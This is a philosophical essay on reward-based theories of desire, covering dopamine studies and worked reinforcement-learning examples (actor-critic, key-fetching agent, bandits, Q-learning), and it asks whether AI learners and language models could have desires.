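Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, argued that dopamine is needed for "wanting" a reward but not for liking it or learning about it. They used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum of rats. Such rats do not feed themselves, so the researchers put sweet and bitter solutions directly into their mouths and watched their faces. The depleted rats licked their lips at sugar and gaped at quinine, as normal rats do. A sedative that makes food more palatable to normal rats had the same effect on them.

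The rats could also still learn. When the researchers paired a sweet taste with illness, the rats came to react to the taste as if it were unpleasant. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine gives rewards and their cues *incentive salience*, a quality that makes them attract an animal's attention and draw the animal towards them. They call this "wanting", with quotation marks, to distinguish it from wanting in the ordinary sense, which may involve conscious goals.

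If this is right, the reward system is essentially a system for wanting, and another system handles learning. But the evidence is weaker on learning than on liking. Learning to dislike a taste differs from becoming more likely to repeat a rewarded action, and rats that make no effort to get food are poor subjects for studying that second kind of learning. According to the 1997 review, animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. But an animal may also press slowly because it wants the food less, so this result does not settle the dispute either.

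Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, considers incentive salience at odds with current results on dopamine and learning. In his view, it reflects an early assumption about the first part of the dopamine burst, made before researchers had distinguished the burst's components. But Schultz does not treat learning as the essence of reward. He says reward has three closely interwoven functions: learning, approach and decision-making, and pleasure. He counts anything with the potential to make us approach and consume it as a reward. So a neuroscientist can accept the prediction-error account in full without accepting Schroeder's view of what the reward system essentially is.

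### Newer challenges to the prediction-error account

Jeong, Taylor, Floeder and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, question whether dopamine signals a prediction error. They propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what usually comes before it, rather than forward from a cue to what follows it, and that dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice got drops of sugar water at random times with no cue. If dopamine signaled a prediction error, the response to the drops should have stayed about the same, or shrunk if the mice came to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew with experience.

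Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals during Associative Learning*, defend the standard view. They gave mice extra rewards besides those that followed a cue. The dopamine response to that cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another cue preceded them. The looking-back model does not predict this difference, but a temporal-difference model does if it represents the time between trials in the right way. Its success depends on an assumption about how the brain represents that time, which nobody can yet observe directly, so the dispute is still open. Pober cites Jeong and colleagues but considers the prediction-error model safe. This understates their challenge, since their main claim is that dopamine does not signal a prediction error.

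Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal*, accept that some dopamine activity signals reward errors, and describe another kind. Mice learned to go one way or the other depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine followed an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the mouse did and how strongly it was already disposed to do it. This signal strengthens the link between a sound and an action because the mouse performed the action, whether or not the action was rewarded. The signal could not teach the mice to pursue rewards on its own, but it helped stabilize associations that reward had already established.

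This finding would change the theory's biology but not its philosophical account of desire. Schroeder defines desire by a signal about reward, and an action prediction error is not about reward. The finding does show that the definition should not mention dopamine, because if every dopamine teaching signal counted as a reward signal, a mouse would want to do whatever it had just done. Likewise, if researchers found that cells other than dopamine neurons compute the reward prediction error, Schroeder would have been wrong about where in the brain desires are, but his definition of desire would be unaffected.

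Jeong and colleagues' account could be a bigger problem for the reward theory. An animal needs to know the causes of bad events as well as good ones, so a signal that an event is worth explaining need not strengthen the behaviour that led to it. If the brain had signals of this sort but none that reinforced behaviour, the theory would falsely imply that people have no desires. No experiment comes close to showing that the brain lacks reinforcing signals, since animals do repeat what brings them food.

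Berridge and Robinson's account poses the most serious threat to the reward theory, because it allows for both a learning signal and desires but separates them. Schroeder argues that desire is the common cause of its familiar effects. If one system made animals pursue things and another taught them, the first would be the better candidate for desire, and a machine that only learned from reward would have only the second.

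### Marge and Homer

Pober assumes that the reward system computes both received and expected reward, and asks which of the two desire depends on. In his first example, Marge has never tasted frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. She tries some at a dinner party so as not to upset her host, loves them, and orders them whenever she can afterwards. In his second, Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one on a whim. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. Marge's prediction error was positive because she expected no reward and received one, while Homer's was negative because he received less reward than he expected.

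Pober thinks the original theory gets both cases wrong. Marge's reward system treated frog legs as a reward as soon as she ate them, so the theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along. Homer's reward system did not treat the candy as a reward, so on the theory he can't have wanted it, even though his mouth watered. Schroeder and Arpaly could reply that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and did not know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a taste he remembered and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. They already accept that people can be mistaken about their own desires. Pober agrees that this reply is available but finds it unnatural. It seems to him that Marge acquired a new desire at the party and that Homer very much wanted that Milky Way.

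A defender of the original theory can add that a person who wants P must be able to represent P, and Marge may not have been able to represent the taste of frog legs until she had tasted them. Schroeder could then agree that her desire began at the party. He could also agree that Homer wanted the bar, but only because he wanted the remembered taste and believed that eating the bar would be an instance of having it. These intuitions therefore don't decide between the two views, and Pober says that his own theory does not depend on them.

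### The revised reward theory

On Pober's theory, to desire P is to expect, through the reward system, that P will be rewarding. The standing desire is the system's readiness to produce a learning signal in response to signs of P. A monkey wants juice if its reward system responds to things the monkey has come to associate with juice, such as a light. The association has to exist in the monkey's brain, so it isn't enough that the light happens to precede juice.

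Pober identifies desires only with lower-level expectations like Homer's, which showed in his watering mouth. Marge, by contrast, expected to hate frog legs in the sense that she believed she would. So a person may sincerely believe that she would enjoy the opera and still not want to go.

In practice the two theories disagree about very few objects of desire. We have learned to recognize some sign of almost everything that rewards us, even if the sign is only how the thing looks, as when a banana's yellow skin comes to predict its taste. Pober's theory excludes only rewards that we have no idea we would like. The main difference is that on the original theory we desire what we would in fact find rewarding, and on Pober's we desire what our reward systems represent as rewarding.

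Expecting P to be rewarding is also different from expecting P to happen. A patient may want to recover and think it very unlikely. This is a problem for Pober if his theory is meant to explain how strong desires are. The dopamine response to a cue depends on the probability of the reward as well as its size, so a cue for a very unlikely reward should produce almost no response. Yet people can desperately want things they have little hope of getting. Pober mentions that the brain may represent the value of a reward separately from its uncertainty. He needs this to be true, because on his theory only the value can determine how much someone wants something.

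### The argument from timing

Pober's main argument is about timing. Desire's most typical effect is action, and action aimed at getting a thing has to happen before one gets it. A response to received reward can come only when the reward arrives, too late to cause the action that obtained it. A response to expected reward can come as soon as there is some sign of the thing. So our occurrent desires, the active states that move us to act, must be responses to expected reward.

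That conclusion is about occurrent desires, whereas Schroeder and Arpaly's theory is about standing ones. Pober connects the two by arguing that an occurrent desire is a standing desire that has become active, just as a lit bulb is the same bulb switched on. If the active desire lies in expected reward, then the standing desire must too.

The timing in Schultz's monkeys is as Pober would expect. (Pober describes an experiment in which only the left of two levers is ever rewarded. This does not match the 1993 design, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) In the easiest task, dopamine neurons began to fire about a tenth of a second after the light and stopped about a tenth of a second later. The monkeys lifted their hands from the key only after this burst, about a quarter of a second after the light. The neurons' response to juice came after the movement was over. Schultz himself writes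 that desire requires a prediction, or at least a representation, of reward.

Schroeder and Arpaly can reasonably reply that a standing desire need not be the same state as the one that triggers action. In the example of the light and the juice, the light acquired its value only because juice followed it. A standing desire for juice could be what gives the light its power to move the animal, through past learning rather than at the moment of action. On this view, received reward explains why the animal cares about the light at all. Pober's argument shows that expected reward is the immediate cause of action. To show that expected reward is also the desire, he needs the light-bulb model, which his opponents need not accept.

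### Whether a desire can be true or false

Schroeder and Arpaly considered placing desires on the expected-reward side but rejected the idea because an expectation of reward is a prediction, which can be true or false. Desires are neither, since a person can want sunshine without predicting it. On Schroeder's account, received reward avoids this problem because activity on that side of the system determines how much reward the animal is getting rather than representing it, so the activity can't be mistaken.

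This objection rests on the traditional idea that beliefs and desires have opposite *directions of fit*. A belief should fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world fits it. Pober replies with the philosopher Bence Nanay's distinction between *intrinsic* direction of fit, which depends on what a state represents, and *extrinsic* direction of fit, which depends on how the person uses the state. Suppose that someone both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. Both states have the same content, which is true if Boston is sunny and false if it isn't. If she wakes to grey skies, she should give up the belief but need not give up the desire, and if she had a machine that controlled the weather, the desire would be a reason to turn it on. So beliefs and desires differ only in extrinsic direction of fit, and a desire may have the same sort of content as a prediction.

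Schroeder already accepts part of this, since he holds that desires get their contents from the same representational capacities as beliefs. Everyone in the dispute agrees that "it will be sunny" can be true or false.

The reply is less successful against another form of the objection. The reward system predicts that sunshine will be rewarding, and it revises that prediction much as a person revises a belief. When a reward falls short, the error lowers the expectation until it matches the reward received. Homer's system will then predict less reward from the next Milky Way. By Pober's own test, which looks at how a state is used, the expectation seems to have the direction of fit of a belief. He can answer that the test concerns what Homer should do, not what some part of his brain does, and that Homer's expectation leads him to buy candy rather than to consider whether it is worth buying.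 Desires also often fade when their objects disappoint us. But then the revised theory implies that a desire can be in error, not merely unsatisfied. This fits Homer's case well, but it departs significantly from how most philosophers think of desire.

### Addiction

The dispute affects how much we should blame people for what they do because of an addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people deserve praise or blame according to the desires their actions come from. They attribute much of an addict's drive to inflated expectations of reward rather than to desire, so they consider her less blameworthy than someone who acts the same way from desire alone.

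The temporal-difference error shows how an expectation could stay inflated. Suppose that a drug is worth 1 to an addict but also adds 0.5 to the error every time she takes it, because it acts directly on dopamine. Her expectation will rise to 1.5, where the error is 0 (1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0). From then on she expects 1.5 and gets 1, but her expectation doesn't fall, because the added 0.5 cancels the shortfall. After an ordinary disappointment like Homer's, the expectation would fall to match the reward.

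On Pober's theory, the argument for reduced blame fails. If desire lies in expected reward, then the addict's inflated expectation is her desire, and she wants the drug as much as her behaviour suggests. Pober still thinks there are probably other reasons to excuse addicts, and he takes no position on whether Arpaly and Schroeder are right to judge people by their desires.

Both sides cite Berridge and Robinson for the claim that addiction affects expected reward, but Berridge and Robinson do not describe their findings that way, and Pober acknowledges that he is translating their results into another framework. Berridge and Robinson hold that repeated drug use makes the brain more sensitive to drug cues, so the addict "wants" the drug more without necessarily predicting more reward from it. Arpaly and Schroeder could welcome this, since a craving independent of how good the drug seems is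 a plausible excuse. Pober could welcome it too, since the extra motivation would at least be a kind of wanting. But it would not be an expectation of reward, and his theory identifies desire only with expected reward.

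## The argument that reinforcement learners have desires, and which part would hold them

Neuroscientists have to infer which brain cells compute received reward and which compute expected reward. In a machine, the two usually come from separate pieces of code, so it should be easier to see which of them, if either, could be a desire. But that assumes machines can have desires at all. The argument that some already do has four premises and a conclusion:

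1. To desire P for its own sake is to use representations of P to drive reward-based learning.
2. Some artificial systems learn from reward.
3. Some of these systems represent things.
4. In some of the systems that do, representations of some P drive the learning.
5. So some artificial systems desire things for their own sake.

The first premise is Schroeder's theory, read as defining desire by its function rather than by a particular brain mechanism. Hardly anyone disputes that programs learn from reward. The claim that they represent anything is more controversial, and the claim that their representations drive their learning is the hardest to defend.

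### Tan's actor–critic

Tan defended the argument in 2019, in an undergraduate thesis at Brown University. The learner in the thesis is an actor–critic program that plays CartPole, a standard test problem in which the program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it from falling over. At each step, the critic estimates the reward from each move, and the actor tends to choose the move with the higher estimate. The critic then compares its estimate V for that move with the reward r that follows. The error is δ = r − V, which, unlike the usual temporal-difference error, has no term for the value of the next state.

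Tan uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of representation, which holds that internal states get their content from how a system uses them to perform a task. Shea sets three conditions. The system must produce an outcome robustly across a range of circumstances. Some process must have stabilized the outcome, so that it doesn't happen by accident. And the system must exploit correlations between its internal states and features of its environment.

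The trained program clearly meets the first two conditions. It keeps the pole up whichever way it leans, whereas a program that always pushed the cart to the right would succeed only if the hinge let the pole fall in only one direction. Feedback is the stabilizing process. Evolution is a more familiar one, but Shea does not require it. He defends this with the example of Swampman, an exact copy of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors, but once he has learned that apples satisfy his hunger, it is natural to explain his reaching for one by saying that he sees an apple. The program is in a similar position, since it did not evolve but has learned to balance the pole.

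Tan is less convincing on the third condition. The thesis's main example is δ, which correlates perfectly with the difference between r and V. But the program calculates δ by subtracting V from r, so they would correlate whatever the pole was doing. V is a better example, because it estimates the average reward from a move and can be wrong. The program's readings of the pole's angle are better still, since they correlate with something in the environment and the program could not balance the pole without them.

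Tan then argues that the program constitutes r as a reward. If the program subtracted r from V, instead of V from r, it would come to prefer moves whose r was lower than predicted. This shows that r has the right role in learning. But r is a number, while Schroeder's definition requires a state of affairs that the learner represents, such as the pole being upright. Tan describes the critic as calculating r from the new state of the cart and pole. If it did, the learner's own representation of the pole would drive its learning, and the argument would succeed. In most versions of CartPole, however, the simulator calculates the reward and the critic only receives it.

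### Desires written in a file

Some arguments that machines have desires don't start from learning. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether things can go well or badly for AI systems, which on one popular theory of wellbeing depends on whether the systems get what they want. Their main examples are *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files of memories, goals and plans. In 2023, Park and colleagues placed several of them in a simulated village called Smallville. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and planned accordingly.

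Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent's desire for P is a sentence in its memory stating that it desires P. The sentence has a meaning and causes the behaviour expected of someone with that desire. They conclude that language agents have desires on action-based theories and on theories like Jerry Fodor's, which define a desire as a representation with the right causal powers. They accept that, on a pleasure-based theory, the agents would lack desires if they cannot be conscious.

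According to the reward theory, this sentence isn't a desire. It guides the agent's plans, but nothing connects it to a signal that strengthens whatever led to success. The agent may remember that its party went well and plan another one, but only because its language model reads the memory, not because the model itself has changed.

### An agent that fetches a key

Suppose a reinforcement learning program controls a figure in a simulated building. The figure starts in a corridor, goes through a doorway and picks up a key. The simulator then gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Every other step earns 0. The program receives an image of the figure's surroundings, which a neural network turns into *learned features*, numbers that come to track things like the distance to the key. The critic and the policy both take these features as input.

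Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, with every estimate starting at 0. On the first successful run, the only error comes when the figure picks up the key, and it is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The estimated value of standing beside the key rises to 0.5. On the second run, the step from the doorway to the key gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, before any reward has arrived. After many runs, the critic's estimates are 1 for standing beside the key, 0.9 for the doorway and 0.81 for the corridor.

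The three theories place the desire for the key in different parts of this agent. The last row of the table is for a version of the agent that also plans ahead.

| Part | Original theory | Revised theory | Action-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The best candidate, if it belongs to the agent | Not the desire, but fixes what is rewarding | Not a desire |
| Critic | Not a desire, only an expectation | The desire, if the agent connects the cues with the key | Not a desire |
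| Policy | An effect of desire | An effect of desire | The basis of the desire, if the agent has beliefs |
| Learned features | Part of the desire, if they trigger reward | Part of the desire | Closer to belief |
| Planner's evaluator | The desire, if its scores drive learning | The desire | Guides action, as a desire does |

Schroeder and Arpaly place desires in the part of the reward system that determines received reward. In a simulator, the reward function plays this role, since whatever it returns is the reward. This is a difficulty for the original theory because the reward function is not obviously part of the agent.

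The critic is the natural place for a desire on Pober's theory, since it predicts reward. But he also requires that the cue and the thing it predicts be associated in the creature's own brain, and this critic only associates the doorway with a number. It would give the doorway the same 0.9 if the reward were for a lamp. Pober leaves open whether a desire has to contain a representation of its object. If it does not, the critic's history with the key may be enough to give it a desire for the key.

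Haas has proposed a theory that suits the critic better. On this *valuational* theory, to desire P is to attribute reward or expected value to P, below the level of conscious thought. The agent then desires the doorway as well as the key, much as Nora wants the kettle to boil. Schroeder and Arpaly would explain a desire for the doorway as a desire for the key combined with a belief that the doorway leads to it, but a critic of this kind has no such belief. Haas also suggests that we may eventually do better to replace the notion of desire with those of reward and expected value. We would then have nothing more to locate in the key agent, because we already know where it computes both.

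To want the key on an action-based theory, the agent needs beliefs as well as a disposition to get it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that some of these theories require very little for belief. On Robert Stalnaker's, for example, a simple reinforcement learner could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. The disposition is in the policy. Engineers often discard the critic and the reward function after training, but the agent goes on fetching keys, and on an action-based theory it still wants them. To a reward theorist, a policy by itself looks more like Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds without wanting it on.

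The learned features represent the key whether or not it is rewarding, so they resemble beliefs. But training adjusts them to track whatever helps to predict reward or choose actions, so the network may track the distance to the key closely while ignoring the wallpaper. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that an agent's values are not just its stored rewards and expected values, and that part of what it values may lie in how it divides up the possibilities. The key agent's features divide rooms by whether they contain a key, which is a sign of what matters to it. On the reward theory, the features must also have the right connection to the learning signal to count as a desire.

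### Agents that plan

A *model-based* agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses these predictions to plan. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari video games, is a well-known example. It simulates various sequences of moves. One part of its network predicts the reward for each simulated move, and another estimates the value of the position where the sequence ends. Together these parts act as an evaluator, which the agent uses to choose between plans.

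If the key agent worked this way, it could imagine having the key while the figure was still in the corridor, and its evaluator would give that imagined situation a high score. This is closer to the ordinary picture of a creature that acts on beliefs and desires, with the model of the building as its beliefs and the evaluator as its desires. If engineers changed the evaluator to score lamps highly, the agent could fetch a lamp without relearning the building, whereas a policy that maps images directly to movements would need retraining.

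Such an agent pursues whatever its evaluator scores highly, which may differ from what the reward function rewards. The evaluator learns from mismatches between its scores and the actual rewards, but a mismatch does not show which feature of the situation earned the reward. If a bell always rang when the figure picked up the key, the evaluator might learn to give high scores to the sound of the bell.

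On the revised theory, a planner also has what the plain critic lacked, because its model connects the doorway with the key. The original theory also requires a learning signal, and a planner may use its evaluator's scores only to select actions. Some methods, however, also learn from imagined experience. Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, uses a learned model to generate imagined steps and their rewards, and computes prediction errors from them. If the key agent learned this way, its own representation of having the key would produce a learning signal.

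### The reward comes from outside

Juan had to see his partner smile for the smile to reward him. If he had been looking at his feet, there would have been no learning signal, and if he had mistaken a grimace for a smile, the signal would still have occurred. On Schroeder's definition, Juan's representation of a smile triggers the signal, whether or not it is accurate.

In the basic key agent, by contrast, the fact that the figure has the key triggers the reward signal, and the agent's representation of that fact plays no part. The simulator checks whether the figure has the key, and if it does, the reward arrives even if the agent's view goes blank. A picture of a key brings no reward, however much it looks like the real one to the agent.

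Experimenters have produced something similar in rats. In a 2001 study that Tan describes, Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated their dopamine neurons directly. The rats' auditory cortex reorganized and became better at processing tones of that frequency. This did not happen when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there. The rats learned from dopamine that the researchers had triggered, rather than dopamine triggered by their own representations of the tone. Tan uses the study as evidence that dopamine causes learning. The study also suggests that a creature can learn from a reward signal without wanting what it learns about, since nothing in the experiment shows that the rats wanted to hear the tone.

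In *Where does value come from?*, the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield compare animals with programs that play video games. A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives the change in its score through a dedicated channel. An animal has no obvious channel of this kind apart from its ordinary senses, so it has to determine for itself what its sensations are worth. They call this "the reward paradox". Haas also treats it as a puzzle about animals, not machines.

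Machines are the puzzling case for the reward theory. How animals get their rewards may be hard to explain, but it fits Schroeder's definition. Someone who still wants to attribute desires to ordinary reinforcement learners can argue that the reward function is part of the learner, or that the critic's own predictions are enough for desire.

### Counting the reward function as part of the learner

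Engineers call the reward function part of the environment, but by "environment" they mean everything the agent cannot change at will. Haas (2023) notes in *The Evaluative Mind* that this often includes parts of the agent's own body. Modellers can also treat hunger as a state of the environment, and the mathematics still works. An animal's dopamine cells are outside the "agent" in this sense, though they are inside the animal. So calling the reward function part of the environment does not settle whether it belongs to the learner.

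A formal boundary between agent and environment is too flexible to settle the question either. Juechems and Summerfield observe that a hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. A modeller could count the nervousness and the vegetarian principles as part of the environment too, but they are obviously part of the person.

Schroeder's definition suggests that a better test is whether the reward function's input can misrepresent P. In the simulated building, a variable records whether the figure has the key. This variable cannot be wrong, because in that world having the key means only that the variable is set. The variable is the fact itself, not a representation of it, so including the reward function in the learner would not add a representation of P.

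Suppose instead that the agent is a robot whose reward for holding the key depends on a pressure sensor in its gripper. It also gets the reward, by mistake, if it grips a pen. The sensor's reading is then a crude representation of holding the key, and it triggers the learning signal. If the robot carries both the sensor and the reward function, there is no good reason to exclude them from the agent. On the original theory, there is a fair case that this robot has a desire, although the sensor is so crude that it is unclear whether the desire is for the key or for any object of that size.

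A different problem arises if a human trainer watches the figure and presses a button when it picks up the key. Her representation of the key triggers the reward, so a boundary wide enough to satisfy the definition has to include her. But she already has desires, so if the wider system wants the figure to get the key, that is only because she does. Dog trainers don't raise this problem, because the dog itself tastes the biscuit.

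### Counting the critic's own predictions

On the key agent's second run, the step to the key produced an error of 0.45 although the simulator gave no reward. The error came from the critic's estimate of the new situation, which it based on the learner's own features. Engineers call it *bootstrapping* when a learner uses one estimate to improve another. So the agent's representations do drive some of its learning.

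The difficulty is that, if bootstrapping were enough for desire on the original theory, the agent would want to stand in the doorway for its own sake and would not want the key. Its representations of the doorway and of the place beside the key both tend to produce positive signals. But picking up the key ends the episode, so the value of whatever follows is 0 by definition, and the reward of 1 for this step comes entirely from the simulator. Having the key is therefore the one event in the episode that the agent's own representations do not make rewarding.

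The critic's estimates also depend on the reward from the simulator. If that reward stops, the critic's estimate beside the key is still 1 but no reward comes, so the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The estimate falls to 0.5 on that run and 0.25 on the next, and the values of the doorway and the corridor then fall too. This shows that the simulator determines what is valuable and the critic only tracks it. It does not prove that the agent never wanted anything, because animals also stop responding to a cue when the food stops coming.

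The revised theory makes better use of these predictions because it treats the doorway as a sign of what the agent wants, not as the thing it wants. It still requires the agent to connect the doorway with the key, so agents that plan qualify more easily than agents with only a critic. Anyone convinced that game-playing programs have desires therefore has a reason to prefer Pober's theory to Schroeder's. Tan could not appeal to bootstrapping because the critic in the thesis does not bootstrap. It uses δ = r − V, in which the program's own estimate, V, can only reduce the effect of the reward, r.

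### Accepting that most of these learners desire nothing

Schroeder and Arpaly could also accept that a typical game-playing program learns from reward without wanting anything. This would do little damage to their theory, because the evidence for it comes from animals, and a program that fetches keys is not one of the clear cases that a theory of desire has to get right. They would also avoid attributing desires to very simple programs that do little more than update a few numbers.

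A drawback of this view is that desire depends on details that may make no difference to behaviour. Two agents could have identical networks and fetch keys in exactly the same way, but if one had learned from a simulator's variable and the other from its own sensor, only the second would want the key. Schroeder can reply that he already accepts such differences, since his theory allows a person to behave just like somebody with a desire without having it.

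The theory would still allow some machines to have desires. Juechems and Summerfield describe a model in which an animal has a target, or *setpoint*, for each of its needs, and an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal closer to its targets. For a thirsty monkey, the reward in this model matches the amount of liquid, which a researcher would normally count as the reward, until the monkey has nearly drunk its fill. Engineers could build a robot on the same principle. Suppose its battery is at 40% and its target is 90%. Charging to 60% reduces the distance from 50 points to 30, so the reward is 20. The robot calculates this from its own battery reading, which could be mistaken. On the original theory, the robot wants its battery to be charged.

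Juechems and Summerfield extend the model to goals that people acquire, such as professional status. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx objects that such views lead to a regress, because if reward consists in satisfying acquired goals, it is unclear how we acquired those goals. The problem is worse for a reward theorist, who explains desires by reward and so cannot also explain reward by desires. Basic needs do not raise this problem, because evolution set the monkey's target for water, just as an engineer sets the robot's target for charge.

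On the original theory, then, the basic key agent in its simulator has no desire for the key. A robot with a sensor might have that desire, and so might an agent that learns from keys it imagines.

### A language model and its reward model

Feedback training with a reward model falls between the simulator and the sensor. A high score doesn't make an answer helpful, and the reward model may well give one to an answer that is confident and wrong. The reward model therefore seems to represent something about answers, unlike the simulator's variable, but it is a different network from the one that learns. The language model may also represent its own answer as helpful, but that representation affects the score only through what the model writes.

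So on the original theory, this training does not give the language model by itself any desires. The two networks together are a better candidate, since during training a representation in one triggers learning in the other. It does not matter that the networks are separate, because an animal's brain also computes rewards and chooses actions in different regions. But the loose connection between the networks counts against the pair. Developers can swap the reward model halfway through training or use the same one for several language models, and they normally leave it out of the finished chatbot.

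On the revised theory, it matters whether the training uses a critic. In some methods, a critic estimates the final score while the model is still writing its answer, so a promising opening can produce a positive error before the reward model has scored anything. Other methods, such as the one DeepSeek used for R1, have no critic. They use ordinary code to compare each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. A model trained this way receives rewards, but no part of the learner has the function of predicting them, so it is hard to see what could be a desire in Pober's sense.

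On an action-based theory of desire, whether a language model wants to be helpful depends on what it is disposed to do and whether it has beliefs. The reward model is only part of how it acquired its dispositions and any beliefs, and how it acquired them doesn't affect whether it has the desire.

On the original theory, the strongest candidate for having desires would be a language model that graded its own answers and learned from the grades. Researchers have already tried this method. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest something similar for language agents, in which the agent would ask its language model after each action how far the action had promoted its goals. They propose this as a way of giving agents something like pleasure, but as they describe it, the agent only makes a judgement. If the judgement also strengthened or weakened the dispositions that led to the action, the agent's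 own representation of success would drive its learning, as Schroeder's definition requires.

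## Whether bandits and table-based learners desire anything

The agent that fetches a key has a neural network whose features track things like the distance to the key. Many reinforcement learners have no such features and store only a short list of numbers. These simpler learners are a good test of the reward theory because they have little besides a learning signal.

### A learner with two levers

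Gamblers call a slot machine a one-armed bandit, and researchers call the problem of choosing between several such machines a bandit problem. Suppose a program can pull a left or a right lever, each of which sometimes pays out a coin. The program stores one number, Q, for each lever, as its estimate of what that lever pays. After each pull, it updates the number for the lever it pulled:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

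The reward r is 1 if a coin comes out and 0 if not. Let α be 0.5 and let both estimates start at 0. The program pulls left and gets nothing, so the left estimate stays at 0. It then pulls right three times. Coins on the first two pulls raise the right estimate to 0.5 and then 0.75. The third pull yields no coin and lowers the estimate to 0.375, which is still higher than the left estimate, so a program that usually picks the higher number will keep pulling right.

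As in Tan's program, the error r − Q has no term for the value of the next state, here because one pull does not affect the next. Nothing in the program represents a coin. If the levers dispensed grapes instead of coins, the program would store the same numbers.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until we connect it to something else, which they take to be preferences over behaviour. If we score a coin from the bandit as 0 and no coin as −1, and start both estimates at −1, every error is the same as before, so the program makes the same choices. The original version looks like a program that wants coins, and the new one like a program that is averse to going without them. Schroeder treats these as different states, but the two programs differ only in where the scale starts. On Abel and Ho's proposal, the numbers mean that pulling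 right is better than pulling left, which is a ranking of the program's own actions and is not about coins.

### A learner with a table

In Q-learning, a program stores a number for each action in each situation. Take a figure in a grid of four squares. A and B form the top row, C is below A, and D is below B. The figure starts in A. There is a crumb worth 0.2 in C and a piece of cheese worth 1 in D, and a run ends when the figure reaches either. From A, the figure can go right to B or down to C. From B, it can go down to D or back to A. The whole table therefore has four numbers, all 0 at first. After each move, the program adds α times the error to the number for that move:

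δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a is the move the figure made in square s, and a′ is the move with the highest number in the new square, s′. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the first three runs might go as follows. The number for going back from B stays at 0.

| Run | Moves | Right from A | Down from A | Down from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Right, down | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
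| 3 | Right, down | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

On the third run, the move from A to B brings no reward, but its value rises because the best move from B already has a value of 0.5, much as value spread from the key to the doorway. In this way the learner comes to give up the crumb for the cheese. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that a learner of this kind can come to prefer an action that leads to a large reward later over one with a greater immediate reward.

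Unlike the bandit, this program has labels for situations. When the figure is in square B, the program uses the label B to choose a move. But no label stands for the cheese. Square D does not even have a row in the table, because the run ends there.

Taking the cheese away after the third run shows what is missing. If the figure always makes the move with the higher number, it will go to the empty square six more times before it switches to the crumb. On the first of these trips, the number for going right from A rises from 0.225 to 0.45, because the program updates it before the figure finds that the cheese has gone. Psychologists run a similar test on animals. They make an outcome stop being rewarding and watch whether the animal stops pursuing it with minimal further training. If it does, Abel and Ho explain, they take this as evidence that the animal had a goal and not merely a habit.

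### What counts as representing an outcome

The least demanding view is that a learning signal is enough for desire. On this view both programs have desires, but it is impossible to say what they desire, since neither has any state that represents a coin or cheese. Schroeder does not hold this view, because his definition requires that representations of the desired thing contribute to the learning signal.

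Dretske's account of representation is more demanding. In an example that Butlin discusses, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state therefore brings food, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. For Dretske, the state has then come to represent red pellets. By this standard, the label B represents the figure's location. The stored estimates may qualify too, since they carry information about how much reward each action brings and the program uses them for that reason. They can also be wrong. For example, the bandit's estimate of 0.375 is too low if the right lever pays out half the time.

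This does not make either program want a coin or cheese. The bandit's estimate, like the one in Tan's program, can only reduce the effect of a reward. In the grid, the value of square B makes reaching B rewarding, which gives the same odd result as with the key agent's doorway.

This changes if engineers put a detector in the bandit's coin tray and the program computes r from the detector's reading. Like the pressure reading in the robot that grips a key, this reading can be wrong, and it triggers the learning signal. If a function that comes from the designers is enough for representation, the device represents coins and constitutes them as a reward. The original theory then implies that it wants coins, although it consists of a switch and a few lines of code.

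Schroeder can resist this conclusion by setting a higher standard for representation. He holds that desires get their contents from the same capacities as beliefs, which suggests that a creature can desire only what it could also have beliefs about. The device uses the detector's reading only to calculate reward, and cannot use it to work out that the tray is nearly full. A rat, by contrast, can presumably notice cheese when it isn't hungry and remember later where it was. But Schroeder's definition allows for representation in perception as well as in thought, and someone could claim that the detector is a very simple form of perception. Schroeder doesn't commit to any account of representation, so he could accept either view.

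The grid learner also fails the higher standard. It has something like a belief about where the figure is, but its number for going down from B combines what is in D with how much that is worth, so the program cannot revise one without the other.

A learner can separate them using only tables. Butlin gives the example of R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward to expect in each state. It chooses by calculating the total reward of every sequence of actions, up to a fixed number of steps ahead. In the grid, two steps are enough for it to find the cheese. If the cheese disappears and R-Max corrects its entry for D after one visit, it will go for the crumb on the next run, whereas the grid learner needed six.

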